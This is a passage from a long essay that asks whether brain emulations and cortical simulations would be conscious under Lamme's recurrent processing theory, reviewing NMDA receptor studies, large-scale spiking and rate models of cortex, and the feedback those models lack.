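The most careful human study, *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing during perceptual integration* (Noorman, Stein and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. It used memantine, a weaker NMDA blocker with few side effects. Participants took 20 milligrams in one session and a placebo in another. About four hours later, when the drug's concentration in the blood was highest, they performed a task in which they looked at versions of the Kanizsa triangle illusion. The researchers trained a program to detect three features of the picture from scalp recordings: a difference in contrast, which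 they took as a sign of feedforward processing; the alignment of some line segments, which they took as a sign of horizontal connections; and the illusory triangle, which they took as a sign of feedback.

The researchers expected memantine to make the triangle harder to detect in the recordings. In the first experiment, with 29 people, memantine made it easier to detect. The effect was 0.77 standard deviations of the differences between the two sessions. A second experiment, with 27 new people, replicated this, with an effect of about 0.65 when the triangle was unmasked and relevant to the task. Memantine had no effect on the signal for contrast, and at most a small one on the signal for alignment. It also did not make participants better at seeing the triangle.

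Noorman and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Memantine may act mainly on NMDA receptors outside the synapses of inhibitory neurons, leaving the visual cortex more active or its responses less variable. It also affects other receptors, including some for acetylcholine, a chemical involved in attention. Their result strengthens the case that NMDA receptors influence the late signals associated with recurrence, because the effect appeared twice and was largely confined to the illusion. But it counts against the idea that less NMDA current always means less recurrent processing. An emulation with NMDA currents only on its excitatory neurons probably couldn't reproduce the effect.

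### Can people see without normal NMDA currents?

People on ketamine can still see at doses that have marked effects on them in other ways, which suggests that visual experience does not require normal NMDA function. *The effects of sub-anaesthetic doses of ketamine* (1996) describes what the psychologist Richard Gregory experienced during an infusion of 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. That is about 30 times the rate Meuwese and colleagues used, although their form of the drug is more potent. Gregory's colour vision, sharpness of sight and depth perception stayed fairly normal, and he could still recognise what he saw. But patterns seemed to move and distort, and he had strong synaesthesia, in which stimulating one sense produces an experience in another.

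People under ketamine anaesthesia may have experiences, since many report vivid dreams when they wake. If they had those dreams during the anaesthesia, they had them while the drug was blocking a large share of the brain's NMDA receptors.

Lamme could answer that ketamine leaves some NMDA receptors working, and that these sustain enough recurrent processing for an experience, though an abnormal one. Or he could say that AMPA receptors sustain it when NMDA receptors can't. Both answers are plausible, and both make NMDA receptors less important than the recurrent processing itself. Both fit the word "possibly" in the 2025 list of the theory's commitments. The finding that anaesthesia abolishes figure-ground modulation in monkeys doesn't help choose between them, because most anaesthetics act on several kinds of receptor.

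The ketamine cases suggest that a moderate error in the strength of the NMDA current would more likely distort an emulation's experiences than remove them.

### Lamme's argument from learning

NMDA receptors matter to Lamme largely because of their role in learning. He pointed out that recurrent processing keeps the sending and receiving neurons active together, which is the condition for strengthening a synapse under Hebb's rule. He thought that a feedforward sweep alone doesn't meet this condition.

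He used this contrast to argue that loops, rather than the involvement of frontal areas, make a reported state conscious. He saw no comparable difference between frontal and visual neurons, since both just fire spikes. He concluded that "we need consciousness to learn".

The contrast between loops and sweeps is too sharp. A strong volley of feedforward spikes can make the receiving neuron fire through its AMPA receptors while glutamate from the same volley is still acting on its NMDA receptors. That also meets Hebb's condition and can strengthen the feedforward connection. Lamme's own list of unconscious effects includes priming, in which a masked stimulus influences a later response. Priming might depend on leftover activity without synaptic change, but it shows that the effects of an unseen stimulus may outlast it.

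The learning experiment Lamme cites is also awkward for him. Takeo Watanabe and colleagues exposed people to faint background motion while they did another task. The motion was too weak for them to tell its direction, yet they later became better at detecting motion in that direction. If they never experienced the motion, people can learn from a stimulus without being conscious of it. Lamme could say that they had an experience they couldn't report, but he would then be using his theory to interpret the evidence for it.

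Even if the argument were right, it would show only that experience is necessary for learning, which does not imply that learning is necessary for experience. Recurrent processing could produce both, in which case someone could prevent the learning without changing the experience.

### An emulation with frozen synapses

Many simulations of cortex keep their connection strengths fixed, as the two-area model does with w₁₄ and w₄₁. A laboratory could show the painting of the village fair to two copies of a much more detailed emulation, identical except that one has fixed synapses and the other can learn.

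Suppose a V1 neuron fires 20 spikes a second for the background and 26 for the juggler's coat, with feedback responsible for the extra 6, and that one second of looking strengthens the feedback by 1 per cent. In the learning copy, the extra firing rises from 6 to 6.06 spikes a second. This increase of 0.06 is far smaller than the variation in a neuron's firing from one trial to the next. Lasting changes in synapses also usually take seconds or longer to develop, while Lamme says that experience begins as soon as recurrent processing does. The two copies would therefore have almost identical loops when, on his theory, they started to see.

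Someone who denies that the frozen copy has an experience would have to say that activity is conscious only if it will leave a trace, or only if it could. The first claim is strange because it makes an experience depend on what happens afterwards. Freezing the learning copy's synapses a second after it first saw the juggler would cancel an experience it had apparently already had. The second claim is more defensible on the causal-structure reading, because the capacity to change is a real property of the system at the time, and the frozen copy lacks it. But Lamme gives no reason why that capacity should matter to experience, except that it accompanies recurrence in brains.

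An experiment on mice helps to separate the immediate effects of current through NMDA receptors from the learning that the receptors start. *Contrasting roles for parvalbumin-expressing inhibitory neurons in two forms of adult visual cortical plasticity* describes mice whose V1 had learned to respond 1.76 times as strongly to a familiar visual stimulus as to a new one. After an injection of ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, the ratio fell to 0.96, and when the drug wore off it returned to 1.79. The mice had kept what they had learned, but V1 couldn't express it without working NMDA receptors. Removing the NMDA current from an emulation to stop it learning would therefore also immediately change how it responded to pictures. Freezing the connection strengths but keeping the current would avoid this.

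Some synaptic changes are much faster, and freezing them would be riskier. Many synapses become weaker or stronger for a fraction of a second after a burst of spikes, which affects how activity in a loop develops while the neurons are still responding to the picture. These brief changes are part of how the circuit normally works, whether or not they leave a memory.

Over days, the two copies would become very different. The frozen one would never get better at finding the juggler, and it could keep information about the fair only as ongoing activity. Researchers also couldn't use Lamme's test of whether learning follows how a stimulus looks, because the frozen copy doesn't learn. Plasticity may also affect whether a loop-free program could keep matching the emulation.

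Severe amnesia shows that people can experience an event without forming a lasting memory of it, but it doesn't show whether they could do so without any synaptic change. In 1953 surgeons removed most of the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events, from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. For the rest of his life he forgot new events within minutes, but he could describe what was in front of him, and no one seriously doubts that he saw it. He could still learn in other ways. Over several days he became better at drawing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror, although he didn't remember having practised. His visual cortex was also intact, and its synapses could presumably change.

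People who study a list of words under ketamine are a closer comparison, because the drug interferes with synaptic change more directly. They can read the words at the time but often remember fewer of them later. However, ketamine only reduces the brain's ability to change. No known patient has a visual cortex that works normally from moment to moment but can't change at all, so the frozen emulation has no exact human counterpart.

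### How much of the receptor to build

The most detailed option is to simulate the receptor's chemistry, including its different subunits and what calcium does inside the cell. This might help predict the effects of drugs such as ifenprodil, but it would do little to settle whether the emulation has experiences. If experience requires a real NMDA receptor, even a program that calculates the movement of every calcium ion doesn't contain one. If only the receptor's effects matter, a simpler model may reproduce them.

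A slow current that depends on voltage is a better compromise. NEST's model neuron already has one and a separate AMPA current, but uses one voltage for the whole cell. Feedback often arrives on distant branches, where the voltage may differ from that at the cell body, so the model might unblock its feedback receptors at the wrong moments. Giving each cell two or three compartments would reduce this error.

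With such a model, a laboratory could repeat the monkey experiment by reducing each current in turn. Weakening the AMPA current should greatly reduce V1's response to the picture, and weakening the NMDA current should mainly reduce the figure signal. The laboratory should measure that signal both in spikes per second and as a proportion of the response. If feedback multiplies the response by 1.3, halving a response of 20 spikes a second also halves the figure signal, from 6 spikes a second to 3, but leaves the proportion at 30 per cent.

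The simplest option keeps only the receptor's effect on firing. The earlier equation for feedback that changes the strength of a response needs one addition, a variable s that follows V4's activity slowly:

τ_N ds/dt = −s + r₄

r₁ = F(I(1 + a s) + b s)

With τ_N at about 100 milliseconds, feedback builds up and fades slowly, as it does through NMDA receptors. Multiplying I by s replaces the magnesium block, because it gives feedback the most effect when V1 is also receiving input from the eyes. On the algorithmic reading, this could be enough if the late figure signal still appeared when it should.

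Leaving out the slowness of NMDA receptors as well could do more damage. Klatzmann and colleagues varied the share of NMDA transmission in the connections within each area of their model. With a share of 0.8, frontal and parietal areas stayed active after the stimulus at about 40 spikes a second. With a share of 0.2, they stayed active at 173 spikes a second, which is unrealistically high. With NMDA receptors alone, the activity didn't last. The model was about access, not Lamme's local loops. But visual loops that have to hold a stable pattern, as Kozuch requires, might be just as sensitive to the share of NMDA transmission.

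## Do existing simulations of several cortical areas have the feedback the theory requires?

The largest simulations of visual cortex contain feedback connections between areas, but they have been run on random noise rather than pictures. The best-known models of mouse V1 respond to pictures but lack a complete loop with a higher area. Feedback that changes how a stimulus is processed appears mainly in much smaller models built to explain a single effect, such as Silverstein's model of masking and the V1–V2 model in *Top-Down Inputs Enhance Orientation Selectivity in Neurons of the Primary Visual Cortex*. In the V1–V2 model, feedback adjusts V1's responses but can't start them.

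### Building a cortex from incomplete measurements

Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model*, modelled 32 vision-related areas in one hemisphere of the macaque brain. Golosio and colleagues later used a model of this kind to measure simulation speed. Each of its neurons is an integrate-and-fire unit whose voltage V follows:

dV/dt = −(V − E)/τ + I/C

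E is the resting voltage of −65 millivolts, τ is 10 milliseconds, I is the current from the neuron's synapses, and C is the neuron's capacity to store charge. When V reaches −50 millivolts, the program records a spike, returns V to −65 and holds it there for 2 milliseconds. A typical excitatory spike from within the same area raises V by 0.15 millivolts, so about 100 of them have to arrive almost together to make a resting neuron fire.

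The number of neurons in a layer is the density of cells multiplied by the layer's thickness and surface area. To keep the model manageable, Schmidt and colleagues included only one square millimetre of each area. Their model of V1 has 197,936 neurons, while they estimate that the real V1 has about 300 million. The whole model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses.

The wiring comes mostly from experiments that injected tracers into monkeys' brains, which had shown whether a connection exists for 76 per cent of the pairs of visual areas. Where nobody had measured how many axons a connection contains, Schmidt and colleagues estimated the number from the distance between the areas, since it falls exponentially with distance. They used the proportion of projecting cells in the superficial layers, along with other tracing data, to decide which layers each connection links. Within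 those limits, they connected individual neurons at random. They set the average delay for signals between areas to the distance divided by 3.5 metres per second.

The strength of the connections was harder to set, because there were no comprehensive measurements comparing synapses between areas with synapses inside an area. Schmidt and colleagues therefore introduced a single number, χ:

J_between = χ × J_within

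J is the strength of an excitatory synapse. When χ was above 1, the modelers also doubled the strength of connections from other areas onto inhibitory neurons, to keep the network stable. With χ at 1, the areas hardly affected one another. At 2 or more, the network jumped at some point into a state where most populations fired at unrealistically high rates. The modelers chose 1.9, which gave the best match to recordings from resting monkeys.

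The same χ multiplies feedforward and feedback connections, so its value reflects how active the cortex is in general rather than what feedback does for vision. A model with relatively stronger or weaker feedback might have matched the recordings about as well, so the fit doesn't show that the loops have the "sufficient strength" Lamme requires.

Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024) built a human successor, described in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*. It covers the 34 areas that make up the cortex of one hemisphere, with 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses. Tracers can't be injected into living people, so the team used diffusion imaging, a brain scan that traces bundles of fibres but doesn't show which way signals travel along them. To separate feedforward from feedback connections, they used a rule derived from macaques, which uses the density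 of neurons in two areas to predict the layers where a connection between them starts.

They set χ at 2.5. At that value, the irregularity of the simulated spikes closely matched that in recordings from the frontal cortex of 13 epilepsy patients. Similarity to brain scans improved on one measure but fell from 0.47 to 0.33 on another. Most populations in the simulated V1 fired at high rates. Pronold and colleagues think the large differences in firing between areas are probably inaccurate, which is a particular problem for using this V1 to study vision.

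### Resting activity that flows towards V1

Both models receive only random spikes as input, which stand in for the parts of the brain they leave out. In both, activity tends to rise earlier in parietal areas than in V1. Schmidt and colleagues describe this as activity spreading mainly in the feedback direction, but this finding is weaker than what Lamme's theory requires.

To find the direction, Schmidt and colleagues calculated how far one area's firing rate had to be shifted in time to match another's most closely. They then looked for the order of areas that best fitted all these shifts. The best order conflicted with the shifts for 196 of the 496 pairs, compared with about 230 when they shuffled the data, so the tendency is real but modest. It also doesn't show whether the signals carry any information about a scene, because it concerns only when areas become active. When they tested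 for causal influence, they found it in only about 4 per cent of the connections between populations in different areas.

Feedback that shapes a percept should have different effects for different stimuli. Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues (2018), in *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex*, used light to reduce feedback from V2 to V1. V1 neurons then responded less to a stimulus confined to their receptive fields, but more to one that extended a little beyond them. Researchers cannot test for this kind of effect in a model that has only random input.

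Matching resting activity is also poor evidence of experience. The V1 recordings and brain scans that Schmidt and colleagues used came from lightly anaesthetised monkeys. Schmidt and colleagues compare the flow of activity in their model to both people's brain activity during visual imagery and slow waves during sleep. People imagining a picture have an experience, but people woken from slow-wave sleep often report none, so we can't use a flow common to both states to tell whether a system is conscious.

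Pronold and colleagues tested how a disturbance spreads from V1 by making one layer 4 neuron there fire an extra spike and comparing the result with an otherwise identical simulation. Within 50 milliseconds, the pattern of spikes had changed in every area. This is about as fast as a feedforward sweep, but a sweep carries information about a stimulus through many neurons at once. The extra spike only changed which spikes occurred elsewhere, and its effects might not show up in the average activity of a population. Pronold and colleagues leave the effects of stimulating V1 more generally to future work.

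### Why not just show these models a picture?

The simulated V1 is too small for most figures. Bullier's numbers imply that a millimetre of V1 near the centre of gaze covers about a tenth of a degree of the visual field. The figure-ground effect that Zipser and colleagues measured extended over 8 to 10 degrees. A square of that size would cover all of the visual field that the simulated V1 represents, leaving no background. The simulation also lacks the long horizontal connections that would normally carry signals about the surroundings, and uses random spikes in their place.

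Random wiring is a more serious problem. Suppose some V4 neurons respond to the juggler's coat in the painting of the fair. For the loop to mark the coat in V1, their feedback has to favour the V1 neurons that represent the coat over those that represent the wall. If each V1 neuron receives K feedback synapses from randomly chosen V4 neurons with an average firing rate r̄, its expected feedback is:

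feedback = J_between × K × r̄

This is the same for the coat neurons and the wall neurons. Feedback might make both groups fire more, but the average difference between them, the figure-ground modulation, would stay near zero however large χ was. A picture also couldn't create the two groups, because the model's V1 neurons have no preferred slant or place in the visual field. Schmidt and colleagues themselves think random wiring below the level of populations is unlikely to be enough for the brain's computations.

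The models also lack the slow feedback that NMDA receptors provide. Synaptic currents decay with a time constant of half a millisecond in the macaque model and 2 milliseconds in the human one. Connections in both models don't change with experience, although that matters less if an emulation with fixed connections can be conscious.

### Mouse V1 with and without feedback

The Allen Institute has built models of mouse V1. *Building a model of the brain* (2021), a review, describes one by Yazan Billeh and colleagues (2020) that has 230,924 neurons and accepts arbitrary visual stimuli. A model of the visual thalamus turns the stimulus into spikes and sends them to V1. The builders used data on cell types and connections to give the neurons realistic preferences for features. The V1 neurons affect one another in loops, but the model includes no higher visual area.

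*Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* used Billeh's model to study what happens when a moving scene suddenly starts or changes. Some excitatory neurons in the superficial layers became more excited and others less. The model produced these opposite responses mainly through competition between visual input and inhibition within V1, although neuroscientists have often attributed them to signals from higher areas. A complicated response in an emulation is therefore not enough evidence that feedback between areas caused it.

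The Allen Institute later added some feedback to its model. According to its *Computational Modeling* page, input from a higher area made the model's electrical signals more like those recorded in living mice. Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023) report this work in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources*, where they simulated more than 50,000 detailed neurons responding to a flash that filled the visual field. The feedback mainly changed the later part of the response, as Lamme would expect.

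But the higher area that sends this feedback is a source of spikes rather than a simulated network, so V1 can't affect it. The model therefore has loops within V1 but not between V1 and another area. A uniform flash also contains no figure, so the late response can't show whether the feedback helps to separate a figure from its background.

### A whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and its partners, led by Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku. It has almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Data for the wiring came from the institute's atlas of long-range connections, which records where axons from each region end. The atlas covers projections in both directions between visual areas, so builders can use it to include feedback to V1. It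 measures how much axon reaches a region, but not how strongly each synapse acts on a neuron.

The institute's published animation shows the cortex at rest. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits) and detailed sensory input. He also warned that building a model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate. The simulation was mainly a test of whether such a large calculation is possible, so it doesn't show whether feedback would produce a late response to a figure.

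The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, which should help it represent feedback that arrives on distant branches. However, the simulator's developers say on Neulite's *Publication* page that they used perisomatic neuron models, which concentrate the active ion channels near the cell body and treat the branches as passive cables. Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, found that some feedback in mice has a non-linear effect on the branches near the surface of V1, so several signals arriving together can do more than the sum of their separate effects. The model may therefore misrepresent feedback in the part of the neuron where much of it arrives.

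Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. *CerebroSim*, published in September 2026, describes simulations on the scale of 100 trillion synapses, nearly 4,000 times as many as in the mouse model. But builders still need to know which neurons exchange feedback, because a bigger network with randomly chosen connections wouldn't separate the juggler from the wall.

### Tracing feedback from cell to cell

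The MICrONS project has begun to supply this information. For *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), Bae, Baptiste and colleagues recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in V1 and three higher visual areas while a mouse watched videos. They then cut the same tissue into very thin slices, imaged the slices with electron microscopes, and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. For some pairs of neurons, researchers can now follow a feedback axon from a higher area to a particular cell in V1 and compare what the two cells responded to.

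Zhuokun Ding and colleagues (2025) used these data to compare connected neurons with unconnected neurons that were close enough to connect. Neurons that responded to similar features were more likely to be connected, and this held for feedback connections too. The macaque and human models assign partners at random, so they leave out this pattern, which could help feedback strengthen some features of a scene and not others.

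Fişek and colleagues found that the effect of feedback also depends on location. They activated neurons in LM, a higher visual area in mice, and measured the effect on V1. The feedback was relatively suppressive when the neurons in both areas represented the same part of the visual field, and more likely to increase activity when they represented different parts. This arrangement might let one part of a figure strengthen the response to another, but the experiment didn't test whether the mice saw figures.

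Builders can't make a complete emulation just by copying the MICrONS wiring. It comes from one animal, and its half a billion synapses are only about 2 per cent of the number in the Fugaku model. Many axons from elsewhere in the brain end at the edge of the sample, so their cells of origin are unknown. The size of a synapse gives some indication of its strength, but the images don't measure how much current it delivers. Builders would still have to adjust some strengths until the model's activity looked right, and they would do better to check its responses to figures as well as its resting activity.

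### Predicting responses without copying the circuit

Another way to model visual cortex is to train a neural network to predict recordings from it. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one on the activity of neurons in mice watching natural videos. It could then predict responses to new videos and to new kinds of stimuli, such as moving dots. The macaque model has never responded to a picture, so if accurate prediction were all that mattered, this network might be the better candidate for having experiences.

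The trained network has a shared core that extracts features from the video, and it calculates each neuron's predicted response from those features. Unlike neurons in a cortex, the predicted neurons don't act on one another. Silencing a thousand V1 neurons in a spiking model would change the activity of the cells they connect to, but deleting a thousand of this network's predictions would leave the others unchanged. The network also has no feedback pathway from LM to V1.

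Its core does have recurrent units, which carry information from earlier moments of the video forward for later use. These might help it predict a late response to a figure if the training data contained one. But training selects whatever calculation predicts the recordings, whether or not the brain performs it. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the network simulates the neurons' responses but doesn't emulate the circuit that produces them.

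A much larger project of this type began in November 2026. *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026), an article in the neuroscience news outlet The Transmitter, reports that researchers at Stanford University plan to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. They will train an AI model on magnetic resonance imaging and recordings of the brain's magnetic field. Both methods measure the combined activity of many neurons, so we couldn't learn which cells exchange feedback from even an excellent "digital twin". It might predict the human brain's late response to a figure very well and still contain no counterpart of the loop between V4 and V1.

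### What would the theory say about each model?

| Model | Feedback to V1 | How its builders set the strength | Visual input | Late response to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex, Schmidt and colleagues | Yes | One factor for all connections between areas, fitted to resting activity | None | Untested |
| Human hemisphere, Pronold and colleagues | Yes | The same method | None | Untested |
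| Mouse V1, Billeh and colleagues | None from higher areas | Not applicable | Images and moving patterns | Only loops within V1 could produce one |
| Mouse V1 with added feedback, Rimehaug and colleagues | One-way | Adjusted to match recorded responses | Flashes | Feedback changes the late response, but there is no figure |
| Whole mouse cortex on Fugaku | Connections between regions based on a tracing atlas | Atlas data don't settle it | No detailed input | Untested |

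On the neural reading, none of these models has experiences, because none contains any cortex.

The algorithmic reading seems too permissive, given what the macaque and human models can do. In both models, signals from V1 affect higher areas, whose signals later affect V1, so both have recurrent processing in the plainest sense. If that were enough, the macaque model would have a visual experience while running on noise. It's hard to say what the experience could be of, since no neuron in the model represents a colour, a slant or a place. A defender could accept an experience with no content. It seems more reasonable to require that the loops organise features into a scene, as Lamme's later work suggests, and neither model meets that requirement.

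Billeh's model comes closer in one respect, because its neurons represent features and its loops affect how they respond. Lamme counts horizontal connections as recurrent, so he couldn't dismiss the model only for lacking a higher area. He could say that loops within a small patch of V1 don't organise enough of a scene. Kozuch's version of the theory excludes the model more clearly, because the loops it requires run between early and mid-level visual areas.

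On the causal-structure reading, the computer matters as well as the program. Schmidt and colleagues ran their model on 1,024 linked computers with 64 parallel threads each, so each thread updated about 63 neurons. Someone who accepts that arrangement as a set of physical loops could reach much the same conclusion about the macaque model as on the algorithmic reading. The V1 model with added feedback would have no loop between areas on any hardware, because its V1 cannot affect the source of the feedback. Wang's predicted neurons don't form loops with one another either, although the network's core might.

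Pronold and colleagues mention a newer macaque model that groups excitatory and inhibitory neurons into clusters, which may help activity spread between areas. If researchers gave each cluster a preferred feature and location, and wired the feedback between clusters as the mouse data suggest, they could show the model a textured square with the feedback intact and then with it cut. If a late signal inside the square disappeared when the feedback was cut, that would be the first evidence from a model on this scale that its feedback loops play the role Lamme thinks they play in the brain.

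## Could a model of average firing rates qualify?

A model without spikes can still have feedback loops, and its V1 can still respond more strongly once the feedback arrives. On the algorithmic reading, such a model could have experiences if it kept enough separate populations of neurons to represent a scene. The best-known rate models of the whole cortex have far too few, because they describe all of V1 with a few numbers. Even with enough populations, losing the spikes might matter if the brain uses their exact timing to bind features into objects. Lamme leaves the role of such timing open.

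### From spikes to averages

To find the firing rate of a population, we count its spikes over a short interval, then divide by the number of neurons and the length of the interval. If 100 neurons produce 100 spikes in 50 milliseconds, their rate is 20 spikes a second. A rate model skips the spikes and calculates the rate directly. The two-area model did this for V1 and V4, and the same equation works for any number of populations:

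τ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + F(Iᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the rate of population i, Iᵢ is its input from outside the network, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection to it from population j. The sum is over all the populations. F often multiplies the total by a constant and turns negative results into zero. After a sudden change in input, the rate covers 63 per cent of the distance to its new value in time τ, if the rest of the network stays the same.

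Averaging removes the times of individual spikes, so the model no longer represents which neurons fire together. Whether spikes arrive together can make a large difference to the neuron receiving them. In the macaque model by Schmidt and colleagues, 100 spikes arriving at once raise a resting neuron's voltage by the 15 millivolts it needs to fire. If the same spikes arrive evenly over 50 milliseconds, they raise it by only about 3 millivolts, because each spike's effect fades. The average rate over the 50 milliseconds is the same in both cases.

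Averaging also hides differences between neurons. Suppose each neuron in half of a population fires 20 spikes a second for vertical lines and 5 for horizontal ones, and each neuron in the other half does the reverse. The population's average is 12.5 for both, so it can't be used to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones.

### A loop made of two numbers

Let V1 receive an input of 20 from the eyes, and let a higher area copy V1's activity and return 0.3 of it as feedback. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both areas respond instantly and that F leaves the total unchanged. Without feedback, V1 stays at 20. With it, V1 settles where:

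r₁ = 20 + 0.3 r₁, so r₁ = 20/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 28.6

If signals take 10 milliseconds to travel each way, the first feedback arrives 20 milliseconds after V1 begins to respond.

| Time after V1's first response | Feedback reaching V1 | V1 activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 | 20 |
| 20 ms | 6 | 26 |
| 40 ms | 7.8 | 27.8 |
| 60 ms | 8.3 | 28.3 |
| Eventually | 8.6 | 28.6 |

So V1 has an early response and a later, stronger one, although the model contains no spikes. Delays of 15 to 20 milliseconds each way would postpone the rise until 30 to 40 milliseconds after the early response, when Lamme found figure-ground modulation in monkeys. If V1 responded gradually, the steps would become a smooth curve. A programmer could also write out the rows as separate calculations with no loop, but spiking models have the same problem.

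The loop doesn't yet produce figure-ground modulation, because it amplifies whatever V1 receives. Suppose we divide V1 into one population for the juggler's coat and another for the wall, and return feedback only to the coat population. Both start at 20, but the coat population rises to 28.6 while the wall population stays at 20. Cutting the feedback removes the difference. This model would pass a crude version of the tests for late modulation and for cut feedback, but only because we decided in advance that the coat was the figure. A model would need many more populations to identify the figure on its own.

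V1's activity is also sensitive to the strength of the loop. If the higher area returned 0.9 of V1's activity, V1 would settle at 200, and if it returned all of that activity, V1's activity would grow without limit.

### Rate models of the whole cortex

Runaway activity is a serious risk in a model of the whole cortex, where many loops run through the same areas. *Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Enhances Signal Propagation in a Large-Scale Circuit Model* (Joglekar, Mejias and colleagues, 2018) examines this risk in a rate model of 29 areas of macaque cortex, with connection strengths taken from tracing experiments. The researchers gave V1 a quarter-second pulse of input and measured the response in 24c, a frontal area at the top of the model's hierarchy. With the overall strength of excitation between areas set at 34, the signal became about 10,000 times weaker on its way to 24c. At 36,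 activity in both areas grew exponentially. When the researchers removed the feedback connections, the abrupt change between these outcomes disappeared.

They solved the problem by increasing excitation between areas and inhibition within each area together. This made the response in 24c about 100 times stronger without destabilising the network, though it was still only about a hundredth of V1's. Inhibition matters even inside a single area of this model. *(Joglekar, et. al, 2018): Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Figure 2*, a reimplementation in BrainPy, sets the strength of local excitatory connections to 24.3 and the excitatory neurons' response to input to 0.066. Their product is 1.6, so without inhibition an area's excitatory neurons would return more activity to themselves than they started with.

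Builders therefore can't give an emulation "sufficient" recurrence just by strengthening feedback. But Joglekar and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't transform its input in complex ways. The model can help explain how a signal crosses the cortex, but not how feedback might organise the signal into a scene.

Rate models can also have layers and rhythms. *Large-scale laminar model of macaque cortex (Mejias et al 2016)* provides the code for a model that reproduces gamma and alpha/beta rhythms within layers, between layers and between areas. In the model, feedforward signals strengthen the gamma rhythm and feedback strengthens the alpha/beta rhythm, as in recordings from monkeys. The model matched those recordings only when its feedback went mainly to the deep layers.

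*Network Path Convergence Shapes Low-Level Processing in the Visual Cortex* describes a later model that closely follows the same design. One excitatory and one inhibitory population form a circuit, a superficial and a deep circuit form an area, and 29 connected areas form the network. The modellers tuned the superficial circuit to the gamma range and the deep circuit to the alpha-beta range, so the frequencies are not a finding. The model does show that a population's average rate can oscillate, and that the rates of two populations can rise and fall in step. Rate models can therefore preserve synchrony between populations, although they lose the synchrony between individual spikes.

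Klatzmann and colleagues gave each of the 40 macaque areas in their model two excitatory populations and one inhibitory one, with separate AMPA and NMDA currents. In a simulated detection task, V1 received a weak input for 50 milliseconds. Its response grew with the strength of the input and faded soon after the input stopped. On some trials, frontal and parietal areas switched to a high level of activity at around 200 milliseconds and stayed there. On others, the same input didn't trigger the switch because the random noise in the network was different. V1's response was nearly the same on both kinds of trial.

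This fits Dehaene's theory, although the modellers fitted one prefrontal area to switch in this way. It supports Lamme's theory much less, because the switched-on areas seem to send feedback that on balance inhibits lower areas, while V1 neurons usually fire more for a figure than for the background. Lamme could still suppose that the visual areas had an experience on both kinds of trial, but the model's V1 has only three populations of neurons, so it's hard to say what the experience would be of.

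The model does show that average rates can produce an attractor, which Kozuch suggests might make a representation stable. Klatzmann and colleagues reduced a single area to one excitatory and one inhibitory variable, which were enough to produce this kind of stability. With no stimulus, the excitatory variable could rest near 0 or near 0.5, with a tipping point at about 0.2. If a stimulus pushed it far enough, it continued towards 0.5 after the stimulus ended, and a small disturbance from there would die away.

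### What the averages miss

Joglekar and colleagues also built a spiking version of their network, with 1,600 excitatory and 400 inhibitory neurons in each area, because rate models can't properly capture the difference between two ways of transmitting a signal. In asynchronous transmission, a population raises its firing rate for a while, with its spikes spread out in time. In synchronous transmission, many neurons fire almost together and set off a similar volley in the next area. They tested asynchronous transmission with a 150-millisecond pulse to V1, and synchronous transmission with a 10-millisecond pulse and stronger connections. Both kinds of signal reached prefrontal areas.

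The rate equation represents brief volleys badly. BrainPy's version of the model sets the time constant τ for excitatory populations at 20 milliseconds. If we ignore the effects of other populations, a 10-millisecond pulse brings the rate to only 39 per cent of the level that a lasting input would produce. Neurons that receive a synchronous volley can fire long before the pulse ends.

The rate model was still right about the main point, since strengthening excitation and inhibition together improved transmission in the spiking network too. The spiking network also had at least one serious error. Its signals moved faster towards the temporal lobe than towards the parietal lobe, the opposite of what researchers find in monkeys. Joglekar and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they gave all axons the same conduction speed and left out the fast magnocellular pathway. A rate model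 with better delays could be more accurate than a spiking model with worse ones at reproducing the order in which areas respond.

Without feedback, activity in the spiking network stayed largely within visual areas, even with strong input. Joglekar and colleagues compare this to preconscious processing, Dehaene's name for Lamme's stage 3. Lamme shouldn't accept the comparison, because this version of the network had no loops between areas and any remaining recurrence was within each area.

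Averages also leave out how much neurons vary from trial to trial, and whether they vary together. If each of N neurons has a variance of σ² and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

Var(r̄) = (σ²/N)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 100 independent neurons, the standard deviation of the average is a tenth of a single neuron's. A correlation of only 0.1 between each pair raises it to about a third. Averaging over a large population therefore doesn't remove the fluctuations its neurons share.

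Feedback can affect these fluctuations without changing the average. In Herrero and colleagues' experiment, blocking NMDA receptors removed attention's effect on the fluctuations but not its effect on firing rates. A rate model that reproduced only the average responses would leave out the effect on the fluctuations. Modellers can recover some of this information without simulating spikes by adding equations for variances and correlations.

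### Does the theory need spikes?

Suppose the painting shows a juggler in a red coat on the left and one in a green coat on the right. A simple model has four populations, which respond to red, green, things on the left and things on the right. All four are active, and would be just as active if the jugglers swapped coats. Neuroscientists use the term "binding problem" for the difficulty of working out which features belong together.

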